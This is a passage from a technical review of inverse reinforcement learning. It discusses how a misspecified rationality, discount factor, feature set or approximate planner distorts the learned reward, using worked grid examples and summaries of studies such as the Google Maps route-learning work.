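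More demonstrations would correct this mistake, because the robot gives each trip too little weight but still counts it in the right direction. If the robot instead overestimates β, more demonstrations may never correct the mistake. Suppose the cell costs 10 and the person has β = 0.1, so they take the long route only two thirds of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 would expect the short route about once in 1,100 trips at that cost, so a single short trip outweighs three long ones. After ten trips, seven of them long, it gives the high cost a probability of 0.0004. With the correct β, the probability would be 0.28 and the robot would take the long route. Further trips will, on average, make the robot that assumes β = 1 even more certain that the high cost is wrong.

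This seems to contradict a theorem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a learner with unlimited data can assume the wrong β for a Boltzmann demonstrator and still rank all policies correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the reward. If the robot could assign the red cell any penalty, it would explain the person's choices with a gap of 0.7 instead of 7 between the two routes and still prefer the long one.

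But the theorem requires that some reward available to the learner reproduces the observed behaviour, and none does with β = 1 and only two possible costs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar condition for a close relative of the Boltzmann demonstrator. There, a wrong level of randomness is equivalent to a rescaled reward, provided the set of allowed rewards includes the rescaled one.

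Rescaling also causes problems when the learner already knows some of the rewards. Since the robot knows that the long route has a penalty of 3, it would estimate the red cell's penalty at 3.7. If roadworks then closed the long route and the only alternative had a penalty of 5, the robot would cross the red cell and incur its true penalty of 10.

Skalse and Abate found a weaker guarantee for a much larger class of demonstrators. If the demonstrator chooses the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, a learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator still recovers the right optimal policies. If the learner instead assumes perfect choices, any departure from that assumption can lead it to a reward with different optimal policies.

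The β result assumes one β for all of a person's choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that methods for training language models on human preferences usually make the same assumption, and proposes a lower β for comparisons where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgement. If reliability varies in this way, no single rescaling of the reward can correct the error from assuming a constant β.

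### Small errors in the discount factor

Learners have no comparable protection against a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate showed that with any such error, a learner is no longer guaranteed to get exactly the right optimal policies. They presumed that a small error would still give similar policies, and tested this two years later.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. It therefore ignores scale and potential shaping. They proved that if the learner's γ or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee can keep the distance between the inferred and true rewards below 0.5. At 0.5, the angle between two rewards is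 60 degrees, close to the 65 degrees between the cleaning robot's camera and its owner's wishes.

Potential shaping explains the result for γ. A learner that assumes γ = 0.90 can add a shaping term with Φ = 1,000 in one cell of the puddle grid without changing how well the reward fits the data. If the person's γ is 0.89, the term does not cancel. Entering the cell adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 and leaving it one step later subtracts 0.89 × 1,000 = 890, so each visit is worth an extra 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal.

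A third theorem in the paper shows that small errors in the observed policy can lead to a distance of almost 1 under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. For example, if two routes have returns of −3 and −3.001, a person with β = 1 takes the better one 50.025% of the time, and underestimating that frequency by 0.05 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. Because the distance ignores scale, this reversal counts as a complete failure, although the robot would lose only 0.001 by taking the wrong route.

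These theorems describe the worst case over all reward tables. A prior that makes rewards in the hundreds very unlikely would exclude the shaping term with Φ = 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

### When better models of people give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of a person must lead to only a slightly wrong reward. In their first theorem, they show that for any dataset with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the learner's model but leads the learner to infer a badly wrong reward.

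The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in a tiny window around each observed action. For example, if the probability density was around 1, multiplying it by a billion in a window of width 10⁻¹² moves only about a thousandth of the total probability, so the two models barely differ. But the demonstrated action lies inside the window, so its likelihood rises by a factor of almost a billion. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a real person is unlikely to have biases at exactly the recorded actions.

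Their second theorem is reassuring. It assumes that the data determine a single best reward and that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which rules out sudden spikes like the one above. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's, where *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens away from its best point. A wrong γ adds at most the following to that divergence:

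$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_{\text{learner}})(1-\gamma_{\text{person}})}\;|\gamma_{\text{learner}}-\gamma_{\text{person}}|$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions and *R*max is the largest reward. With four actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3. That is too loose to be useful, because the divergence between a person who always picks the same action and a model that expects random choices is only 1.4. The theorem shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but experiments are needed to measure how large the error is.

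Hong and colleagues ran exact tests on three grids with a goal, lava, and a waypoint where the agent could settle for a smaller reward. The demonstrator either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping or put too little weight on later rewards. They calculated how often the demonstrator visited each cell, so the data contained no sampling error. In every grid, a small mismatch led to a small error in the learned reward.

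The only unknown in these grids was the reward for reaching the goal, so the learner could not add a shaping term. This largely explains the disagreement with Skalse and Abate, who criticise the assumption of a single best reward. A learner that infers three obstacle penalties is closer to the setting of the reassuring theorem, while one that infers an independent reward for every transition is closer to that of the negative results.

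Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. They trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. As they blended more of this policy into a learner's model that began with near-optimal play, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell steadily. This is encouraging, but at the far end of the blend the learner's model was identical to the demonstrator, which is the inverse crime again.

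### Features that are slightly wrong

Describing the reward with a few features prevents many of these problems, but the features have to be right. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) tested what happens when they aren't. They built 10 by 10 grids where moves succeeded 70% of the time and the reward was a weighted sum of five random features. The expert demonstrated an optimal policy in ten trajectories of 100 steps.

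They compared four methods, three of which adjust the feature weights by gradient descent until the resulting policy matches the demonstrations. Plain gradient descent takes steps based on the weights, natural gradients take steps based on how much the policy changes, and RPROP adapts the size of each weight's step. The fourth method, max margin, is an older algorithm by Abbeel and Ng that searches for a policy with the same average feature totals as the expert's. The table shows the average squared difference between the learned and expert action probabilities.

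| Features given to the learner | Natural gradients | RPROP | Plain gradients | Max margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Random mixtures of the true ones | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.070 |
| The true ones plus noise | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.138 | 0.247 |

With the true features, plain gradient descent has the lowest average error. With noisy features, its average error is seven to eight times that of natural gradients and RPROP. A researcher who ran only the test with true features could pick a method that performs poorly when the features are imprecise. The averages for noisy features are uncertain. The standard deviation for plain gradients was 0.34, which suggests that a few very bad runs account for much of the difference. The table measures disagreement with the expert, not regret, so it doesn't show how much reward the learned policies lost.

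The second row is a purer test because the mixtures contain all the original information and can still express the true reward exactly. Max margin got worse anyway because it depends on the features' scales. A small mismatch in feature totals counts as harmless under max margin, but if the true weight of a feature is 1,000, a mismatch of 0.01 reduces the total reward by 10.

Random noise is a fairly mild error compared with a learned feature that systematically leaves something out.

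### A perfect fit to an ambiguous reward

A learner can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour almost perfectly without recovering the reward. *Gridworld navigation*, a study in the documentation of the reward-estimation library econirl, gives an example on an 8 by 8 grid. The reward consists of a penalty for each step, a bonus for reaching the goal and a small penalty for distance from it. The study simulated 500 agents for 20 steps each and repeated this three times.

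The best estimator, which uses the same model that generated the data, matched the agents' choice probabilities to within 0.0004 on average. But the study reports neither the estimated rewards nor the regret. It explains that a choice depends on differences between actions, and that the step and distance penalties are the same for every action in a given cell. Subtracting one action's features from another's therefore leaves only the goal bonus. The matrix of these differences has rank 1, although there are three weights to estimate.

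This check covers only the immediate reward. The step penalty also affects later rewards, because some moves lead to the goal sooner, so it doesn't cancel out of the demonstrator's choices. But potential shaping shows that, at γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per step has exactly the same effect on behaviour as an extra 0.9 for entering the goal, so the step penalty and the goal bonus can't be distinguished from the data. The distance penalty does have a distinct effect, because it makes cells near the goal more attractive, but the effect is small because the penalty is less than 0.09 per step.

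In the same grid, the regret of the best estimator's policy would still be meaningful, and probably close to zero. In a changed grid, the regret would depend on which of the equivalent rewards the learner happened to choose. If someone added a second exit without a bonus, an agent penalized for every step would have a reason to use it, but one rewarded only for reaching the goal would not.

Wirgin defends the inverse crime partly because it can expose ambiguities like this. In his example, a researcher tries to locate a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Even with a perfect model and no noise, a single frequency gives infinitely many possible positions, half a wavelength apart. A second frequency rules out the false ones, much as demonstrations under a second discount factor can resolve the ambiguity in a reward. Wirgin also shows that a mismatched model can hide the problem. If the data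 follow a quadratic formula and the researcher fits a straight line, the fit gives a single wrong answer.

An extra assumption can also make the reward unique. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is enough to know one policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state. An experimenter can ensure this in a simulation, but with real people it is another assumption that could be false.

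### People behave differently from simulated experts

The ranking of methods in a matched test does not always hold once the match is removed, as the grid results of Neu and Szepesvári show for reward learning. Defenders of matched tests sometimes argue that the ranking should hold even if the scores are too optimistic. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) made this argument for image restoration, and its ranking held under a different simulated blur.

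Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found another case with human data. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that looks like the expert's. The researchers trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, used human demonstrations.

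The reward ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*) worked best with simulated experts and −ln(1 − *D*) worked best with people, where *D* is the classifier's probability that the behaviour came from the expert. A plausible reason is that the first reward has no lower limit as *D* approaches zero, so it severely penalises anything the expert never does. People pause to think, and the agent may be unable to match their timing exactly. With human data, comparing only the states the demonstrator reached, and not their actions, also helped.

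Part of this difference may come from how the demonstrations were collected. People could stop when they thought they had finished, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps. Testing a simulated expert with the same freedom to stop would show how much of the difference this explains. Orsini and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions from two tasks.

Human demonstrations can be easier to learn from than synthetic ones. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a robot-control model averaged 56.7% on three groups of tasks when trained on successful synthetic demonstrations, compared with 97.7% when trained on human demonstrations. The two datasets had the same number of episodes and the same source of starting positions, but the movements in them differed. Simulated demonstrations can therefore make a method look worse, as well as better, than human demonstrations would.

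Some human behaviour needs a different kind of model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann rule describes someone who chooses imperfectly, not someone who is still learning what is good. A beginner's early mistakes may reflect false beliefs that later disappear, and a reward learner will misread those mistakes if it treats them as random slips with a fixed β.

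### Changing one assumption at a time

A matched test is still a good place to start, because any failure there, such as AVRIL's overconfidence in the 100 grids, can't be due to a mismatch between the demonstrator and the learner's assumptions. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that map electrical conductivity inside the body, likewise recommends a noise-free matched test to find faults in a program, followed by tests on data from an independent model.

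In a tabular environment, a researcher can make that second stage precise:

1. Run the matched test and record the regret, the coverage of the intervals and the log-density of the true reward.
2. Change one property of the demonstrator or of the learner's features. Keep the true rewards, starting cells and number of demonstrations the same.
3. Compute two reference posteriors from the new data, one with the learner's old assumptions and one with the correct ones.
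4. Plan from both posteriors and compare the returns under the true reward.
5. Repeat with larger changes and more data, then combine the changes that did the most damage.

Step 3 matters because a new demonstrator may also provide less information. If β falls from 2 to 0.1, regret will rise even for a learner that knows the new β. The difference between the two returns in step 4 is the loss caused by the false assumption alone, and it can serve as a fourth term in the earlier split of regret. In the two-route example, assuming a β of 0.1 instead of 1 adds 2.34 to the expected regret.

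Several of the works above suggest ways to break each assumption:

| Assumption | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Reliability, β | Pair every true β with every assumed β |
| Choice rule | Use a short-sighted or overconfident demonstrator |
| Transition probabilities | Let the demonstrator underestimate the chance of slipping |
| Features | Mix them or add noise before giving them to the learner |
| Shared observations | Let the demonstrator see an obstacle that is missing from the record |
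| Prior | Draw the true rewards from a different distribution |

Bajgar and colleagues made the first change for QVIRL, using four values of β from random to optimal behaviour. The effect on the predicted actions depended on both the mismatch and the amount of data, so the fifth step varies both. For the second change, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reuses a benchmark by Shah and colleagues with random 14 by 14 grids and several kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. The score is the true return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, so planning errors don't affect the comparison.

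It also helps to measure how much each change alters the data the learner uses. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for reconstructing objects from scattered waves, was trained on data from one numerical solver and tested on data from less accurate ones. The measurements differed by up to 10%, but the adjoints, which the method computes from them, hardly changed. Good performance after such a change is only weak evidence of robustness. In a grid, the equivalent check is to compare the two demonstrators' action probabilities in the cells they visit.

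## Replacing exact planning with approximate planning

The tests in the last section changed the demonstrator and kept the planner exact. In a large environment, the researcher usually has to approximate the planning. This affects the learned reward as well as the final policy, because a learner plans many times while working out the reward.

### The planner inside the inference

A Bayesian learner such as PolicyWalk needs the optimal Q-values for each candidate reward before it can score that reward. Methods that look for a single best reward also have to plan repeatedly. For example, maximum entropy IRL raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the learner's current policy does, so it has to recompute that policy after each change to the reward.

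If the planner makes a mistake, the learner attributes its effects to the reward. In the two-route example, one demonstration of the long route raised the probability that the red cell costs 10 from 0.10 to 0.48. Suppose the planner overestimates the cost of the long route by 1, so that it appears to cost 4:

$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{cost } 1) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-1}} = 0.047, \qquad P(\text{long} \mid \text{cost } 10) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-10}} = 0.998$$

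$$P(\text{cost } 10 \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.998}{0.1 \times 0.998 + 0.9 \times 0.047} = 0.70$$

The data haven't changed, but the person now seems to have accepted a worse route to avoid the red cell, so the cell looks more dangerous. If the planner had overestimated both routes by 1, the probability would have stayed at 0.48, because it depends only on the difference between the two estimates.

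This error can add up over demonstrations instead of averaging out. If every Q-value is within *e* of the right one, the log-probability of each demonstrated action can be wrong by up to 2β*e*, and each action can shift the log-odds between two candidate rewards by up to 4β*e*. With β = 2 and *e* = 0.01, 25 demonstrated moves can distort the odds by a factor of about 7, and 250 moves by a factor of almost 500 million. That is the worst case, in which all the errors favor the same reward, but a planner with a systematic fault can come close to it.

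A planner's error can also go unnoticed when the learner uses the same planner to infer the reward and to choose a route. Suppose the red cell's true cost is 2.5, the learner considers any cost possible, and it has unlimited data from a person with β = 1. With the faulty planner, the learner infers a cost of 3.5, which preserves the gap of 0.5 between the routes. If it then chooses a route with the faulty planner, it compares 3.5 with 4 and correctly takes the short one. An exact planner compares 3.5 with 3 and takes the long one, for a regret of 0.5. A better planner can therefore make the robot's behaviour worse if the learner inferred the reward with the old one.

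### Updating the policy a little at a time

Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL train a neural network policy alongside the reward instead of solving each planning problem exactly. After each change to the reward, the policy gets a few updates and may still be far from the best policy for that reward.

In the two-route example, suppose people cross the red cell on 27% of trips, which fits a cost of 4 at β = 1, and the learner currently estimates the cost at 5. A policy that matched this estimate would cross on 12% of trips, less often than people do, so the learner should lower its estimate. But if the policy still reflects an earlier estimate of 2, it crosses on 73% of trips, and the learner raises its estimate further above 4. The error disappears if the policy comes to match the current estimate and both stop changing. If training stops earlier, or the policy gets stuck, the learned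 reward keeps some of the error.

In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to plan accurately but less often. Their method, BO-IRL, solves the planning problem for a few rewards, uses a Gaussian process (a statistical model of an unknown function) to predict how well other rewards would fit, and then tests the most promising one. Rewards that differ only by shaping should fit equally well, so BO-IRL largely cancels out shaping by comparing rewards on how strongly they favour the expert's trajectory over random trajectories from the same start.

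On a 6 by 6 grid, the methods reached the expert's level of true reward as follows:

| Method | Runs that succeeded | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | 80% | 630.5 |
| BO-IRL | 70% | 16.0 |
| Adversarial IRL | 70% | 70.4 |
| Guided cost learning | 40% | 277.5 |

The methods' iterations involve different amounts of work, and the two adversarial methods took less computing time because they never plan exactly. They also couldn't use the known transition probabilities. The first two rows give the clearest comparison, with BO-IRL needing to solve about a fortieth as many planning problems as the other method. But the reward in this grid had only three parameters, and a Gaussian process has much more trouble making predictions when hundreds of cells each have a separate reward.

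In a simulated robot-arm task, BO-IRL's success rate fell late in the search. It had found a reward function that fitted the demonstrations better than an earlier one but rewarded the arm for being anywhere within a wide distance of the target. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the demonstrations. An inaccurate planner can also make a wrong reward function fit too well, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart without exact Q-values.

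### Using the expert's policy to estimate values

Economists found another way to avoid repeated planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows how the economists' methods relate to maximum entropy IRL. The conditional choice probability (CCP) method first estimates the expert's policy from how often the expert took each action. It then calculates the value of each action, assuming the agent follows this policy afterwards.

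This policy's occupancies are the same for every reward, so the computer calculates them once, and each new candidate reward needs only a matrix multiplication. A refinement called nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL) repeats the procedure with the improved policy, usually fewer than ten times. The table gives the training times in seconds.

| Environment | States | Full planning at every step | NPL | CCP |
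|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectworld, 16 by 16 | 256 | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 64 by 64 | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |
| Mountain car, on a grid of positions and speeds | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |

The weak point is the estimate of the expert's policy. If every demonstration in the puddle grid goes along the bottom, the learner has to estimate what the expert would do on the left side without any data from there. If it assumes random moves, it values the left route as if the expert would wander, even though the two routes are equally good.

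Sanghvi and colleagues found the expected loss of accuracy in a grid with obstacles, where three features described every cell. With few trajectories, full planning gave good rewards, but both shortcuts gave poor ones. Full planning needed only the expert's average feature totals, which a few trajectories can establish, while the shortcuts needed the expert's policy across the grid. With more trajectories, their results converged. In the other two environments, all three methods did badly with little data and well with more, so the shortcuts saved time without a clear loss of accuracy.

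### A learned planner that cost more than the bias

Another reason to replace the planner is that a person with a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness, plans differently from an optimal agent, so a learner might do better by learning the person's planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised cells.

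The learner used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate ten sweeps of value iteration. Because the network is differentiable, the learner can work backwards from observed behaviour to the reward that would produce it. One version trained its planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. A second version had 8,000 policies and no known rewards. It started from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

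Each score below is the true return from planning optimally with an inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns average results from the paper's appendix, over five biased demonstrators who always chose what looked best to them and six demonstrators who also made Boltzmann errors.

| Planner used for inference | Optimal demonstrator | Biased, no random errors | With random errors |
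|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, assumes optimal choices | 98.1 | 95.3 | 48.1 |
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 87.3 | 86.4 | 47.4 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 73.9 | 74.8 | 84.8 |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 86.9 | 86.5 | 92.5 |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 88.5 | 86.6 | 85.8 |

(The main text gives 86.2 for the last method with an optimal demonstrator, but the appendix lists that number under a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.)

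The first two rows make the same assumption about the person, so the gap of 10.8 points in the first column comes from the approximate planner. With the exact planner, ignoring the biases lowered the result by only 2.8 points on average. Learning the biases gave almost no improvement over a network that ignored them. Part of the loss from approximate planning may come from a short horizon. Ten sweeps carry information about a reward roughly ten cells, while opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart.

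Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is far larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The last column, where demonstrators made random errors, limits that conclusion. There, the exact planner lost about half the available reward because of its false assumption, and a learned planner did far better. The experiment didn't include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann choices. Since a network with that assumption scored 84.8 on these demonstrators, an exact version might have matched the learned planners. The results support exact planning when the assumed choice rule is roughly right, but they don't show that exact planning makes up for a badly wrong one.

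Another result shows why the learned planner needed a sensible starting point. Without one, the second version of the learner predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in rearranged grids with 72% accuracy, better than any other method, but planning with its inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted only 26% of moves, partly because many cells have several equally good moves, yet planning with the rewards inferred using it achieved 98.1%. When the planner and the reward can both change freely, a planner that minimises reward, paired with the correct reward with its sign flipped, predicts exactly the same behaviour as the correct pair. Shah and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that no amount of behaviour can rule out such combinations without further assumptions.

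### When a shorter horizon helps

A planner can also reduce computation by looking only a few moves ahead, but this can badly distort the learned reward. If the planner looks two moves ahead in the puddle grid, the goal is beyond its range from the bottom middle cell, and moving right appears no better than bumping into the wall. To explain why the expert keeps moving right, the learner has to assign a reward to somewhere nearby, perhaps the bottom right corner. An exact planner given that reward might send the robot to the corner and leave it there.

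With little data, however, a shorter horizon can improve the result. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner use a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's true one, γ₀, both to infer the reward and to plan with it. They give the following bound on the learner's loss from any state, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

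*N* is the number of demonstrated state–action pairs, |*S*| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at the chosen discount factor. The first term represents overfitting and grows with γ̂, because a learner that looks further ahead has more ways to explain the same few demonstrations. The second term is the error from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it vanishes when γ̂ equals γ₀. Together, the two terms suggest that an intermediate value of γ̂ is best.

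The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound, which is much too loose for choosing γ̂. With 100 states, 100 demonstrated pairs, rewards up to 1, γ₀ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 99 for every γ̂, and no policy can lose more than 100. The proof also measures only the distance from the true reward to the closest reward that fits the data. A good candidate always exists, because the true reward itself fits an optimal expert's moves, but an algorithm may pick a different one.

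Xu and colleagues used four kinds of task with γ₀ = 0.99. Two were grids with rewarded goals, one with 100 states and 4 goals and the other with 225 states and 6 goals. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. They generated ten environments of each kind and ran linear programming IRL and maximum entropy IRL on varying amounts of data. For each dataset, they tried 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99, learned a reward with each from 80% of the data, and kept the discount factor that best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20%.

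In every task, with every amount of data and both algorithms, the best discount factor was below 0.99. With it, the learner chose the expert's action in more states than with the true discount factor. The discount factor chosen from the held-out data was almost as good as one chosen with access to the expert's action in every state.

The best discount factor was high when there was very little data, fell sharply as data were added, then rose gradually. The bound predicts only the rise, since more data shrink the overfitting term. Xu and colleagues explain the high start by saying that a learner that has seen very few states can guess what the expert would do elsewhere only by looking far ahead.

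Their measure counts the states where the learner's action differs from the expert's. In the puddle grid, going up from the start would count as an error if the expert goes right, even though both moves are optimal. A wrong move that loses almost no reward also counts as much as one into the puddle. With at most 225 states in the grid tasks, they could have calculated the regret exactly and shown how much reward the shorter horizon gained.

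The result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorem about small errors in γ. The theorem assumes unlimited data, whereas Xu and colleagues measured typical errors with limited data. The learner also planned in the same environment with the same short horizon, so errors in the reward and the planner could partly cancel. The experiments don't show that the learned reward would work with a longer horizon or in a new environment.

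### A road network with 200 million states

Exact planning over a list of states can also work on large, real-world problems. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned route preferences from 110 million trips on a worldwide road network. The network has 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto another stretch.

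Size matters less here because the outcome of each turn is certain, every trip ends at a known destination, and no road has a positive reward. Finding the best route is then a shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves exactly without repeatedly visiting every state. Most stretches of road also lead to only a few others. A reward table needs one number for each turn and works for any destination, while a policy table would need a separate entry for every destination.

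Planning once is still much easier than planning throughout training. Barnes and colleagues made that feasible in three main ways:

1. **Graph compression.** They split junctions with many exits into several with fewer, which loses nothing, and merged any stretch with only one exit into the next. In their test region, this cut the number of states from 124,402 to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no change in accuracy.
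2. **Parallelism.** They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, using only the trips assigned to it.
3. **Initialisation.** Maximum entropy IRL adds up the exponentials of the returns of all routes to the destination. The usual calculation starts from zero everywhere else and spreads outwards one road at a time. Barnes and colleagues started from the best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds cheaply.

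In the two-route example with a penalty of 1 for the red cell, the full sum is *e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻³ = 0.418. The best route alone contributes 0.368, so the calculation starts with 88% of the sum. On the road network, starting from the best route made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

They also developed a planner that considers all routes for the first *H* steps and only the best route after that. At *H* = 0 it resembles max-margin planning, at *H* = 1 it is the Boltzmann demonstrator, and without a limit it is maximum entropy IRL. With *H* = 10, training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL and accuracy was slightly higher. A finite *H* also avoids a failure that occurs when rewards are close to zero. Circling the block then carries almost no penalty, so the sum over all routes, including infinitely many with extra loops, becomes infinite.

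Several approximations remained. Merging roads is exact for a linear reward but not for a neural network. Regional models can't share what they learn, and accuracy dropped by up to 9% when Barnes and colleagues tested a model outside its region. They also used fixed predictions of travel time and learned a single reward for each region instead of a posterior over rewards.

Nobody knows the true reward behind the 110 million trips, so the researchers couldn't compute regret. Instead, they measured how often the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the route a traveller took, using trips from before or after the training period. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested only in a group of cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

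Most of the gain came from a more detailed reward. In the test cities, the new planner matched 45.5% of driving routes when the reward was linear and 50.3% when it combined a neural network with a separate parameter for every road. Maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1% with the same detailed reward, and the 0.2-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.051). Considering only the single best route was a worse approximation, matching 46.8% of routes.

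A match rate is a weaker measure than regret. It counts an equally good alternative as a failure, and it rewards a model for copying travellers' mistakes. The trips also came from people using active navigation, many of whom were presumably following a route Google Maps had suggested. But some of the learned corrections are easy to verify. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to send drivers down that road.

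A simulated test could measure regret on the same network. Barnes and colleagues already had a fast planner, so a researcher could assign a reward to every road, generate artificial trips and compare the learned routes with the best ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues did something similar on the much smaller road network of Börlange in Sweden, where they also had no true reward for the real trips. They generated trips using a reward from an earlier study, so they could check whether each method recovered the expert's return.

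## Learning rewards from high-dimensional observations

The road network in the Google Maps study was huge, but its states still came from a list, and the most accurate reward had a separate parameter for every road. A learner that works from camera images or text has no such list, so it must learn which situations are alike. If it gets this wrong, it can produce a confident reward estimate for a situation its data don't cover.

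### Two cells with the same features

In a table with one reward per cell, a cell that the data give no information about keeps its prior uncertainty. A neural network calculates every reward from shared features, so training on one cell also changes the estimates for cells with similar features. Networks could not handle images without this generalization, but it can also produce wrong estimates.

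Suppose the long route in the two-route example crosses three white cells that cost 1 each, while the short route crosses the red cell, which costs 1 or 10. The learner's only feature records whether a cell is paved, and both red and white cells are. From trips elsewhere, it has learned that a paved cell costs 1. Every reward in its posterior therefore gives the red cell a cost of 1, and it takes the short route, for a regret of 7 if the true cost is 10. A cautious objective such as CVaR doesn't help, because the posterior contains no reward in which the red cell costs more.

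Demonstrations of the long route don't correct this mistake. After ten demonstrations, a learner with a table is practically certain that the red cell carries a penalty of 10. The learner with one feature has to treat all ten as slips, each with a probability of 12%. A researcher who checked the fit would notice something wrong, because ten such slips in a row have a probability below one in a billion.

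The fault is harder to notice when the learner has to infer the value of paving from the same trips. Suppose the red cell has a reward of −10 and the learner has unlimited data from a person with β = 1. It infers that each paved cell is worth +3.5, which exactly reproduces the gap of 7 between the routes. It predicts the person's choices perfectly and takes the long route, so its regret is zero. But if a detour across five white cells opens, it takes the detour because it has learned to prefer more paving, and its regret is 2.

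A person can read a list of hand-written features and see that colour is missing. The features inside a network have no names, so the omission may only show up in the robot's behaviour.

### Adversarial IRL on Atari games

After the usual preprocessing, an Atari game gives a learner 28,224 numbers at each step, while a simulated humanoid robot, one of the harder control tasks, gives 376. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tested whether adversarial IRL could cope with this. Like adversarial imitation, this method trains a classifier, but it gives the classifier a special form so that a reward function *f* can be read off it:

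$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here *D* is the probability that the move came from the expert and π is the agent's current policy. The agent trains on *f*, the classifier trains on the agent's new moves, and the two steps alternate.

Tucker and colleagues first made only the changes needed for images, and this version never did better than random play on Atari. They then trained the classifier on moves from several earlier policies as well as the current one, and kept the mean and spread of the reward constant. In some versions, they also gave the reward network a compressed description of each frame from an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it.

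With eight expert trajectories, the best versions came close to the expert in Catcher, a simple game where a paddle catches falling blocks. In the Atari racing game Enduro, the unmodified version scored zero. Two of the improved versions scored some points by accelerating and staying on the road, but they kept hitting other cars and remained far below the expert, which scored over 400.

Overfitting was part of the problem. With few frames to train on, the classifier too often rejected new recordings from the same expert, so its output was a poor guide for the agent. In Enduro, the compressed description reduced this overfitting more than training on 16 times as many frames did. But the extra frames improved the game score more, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

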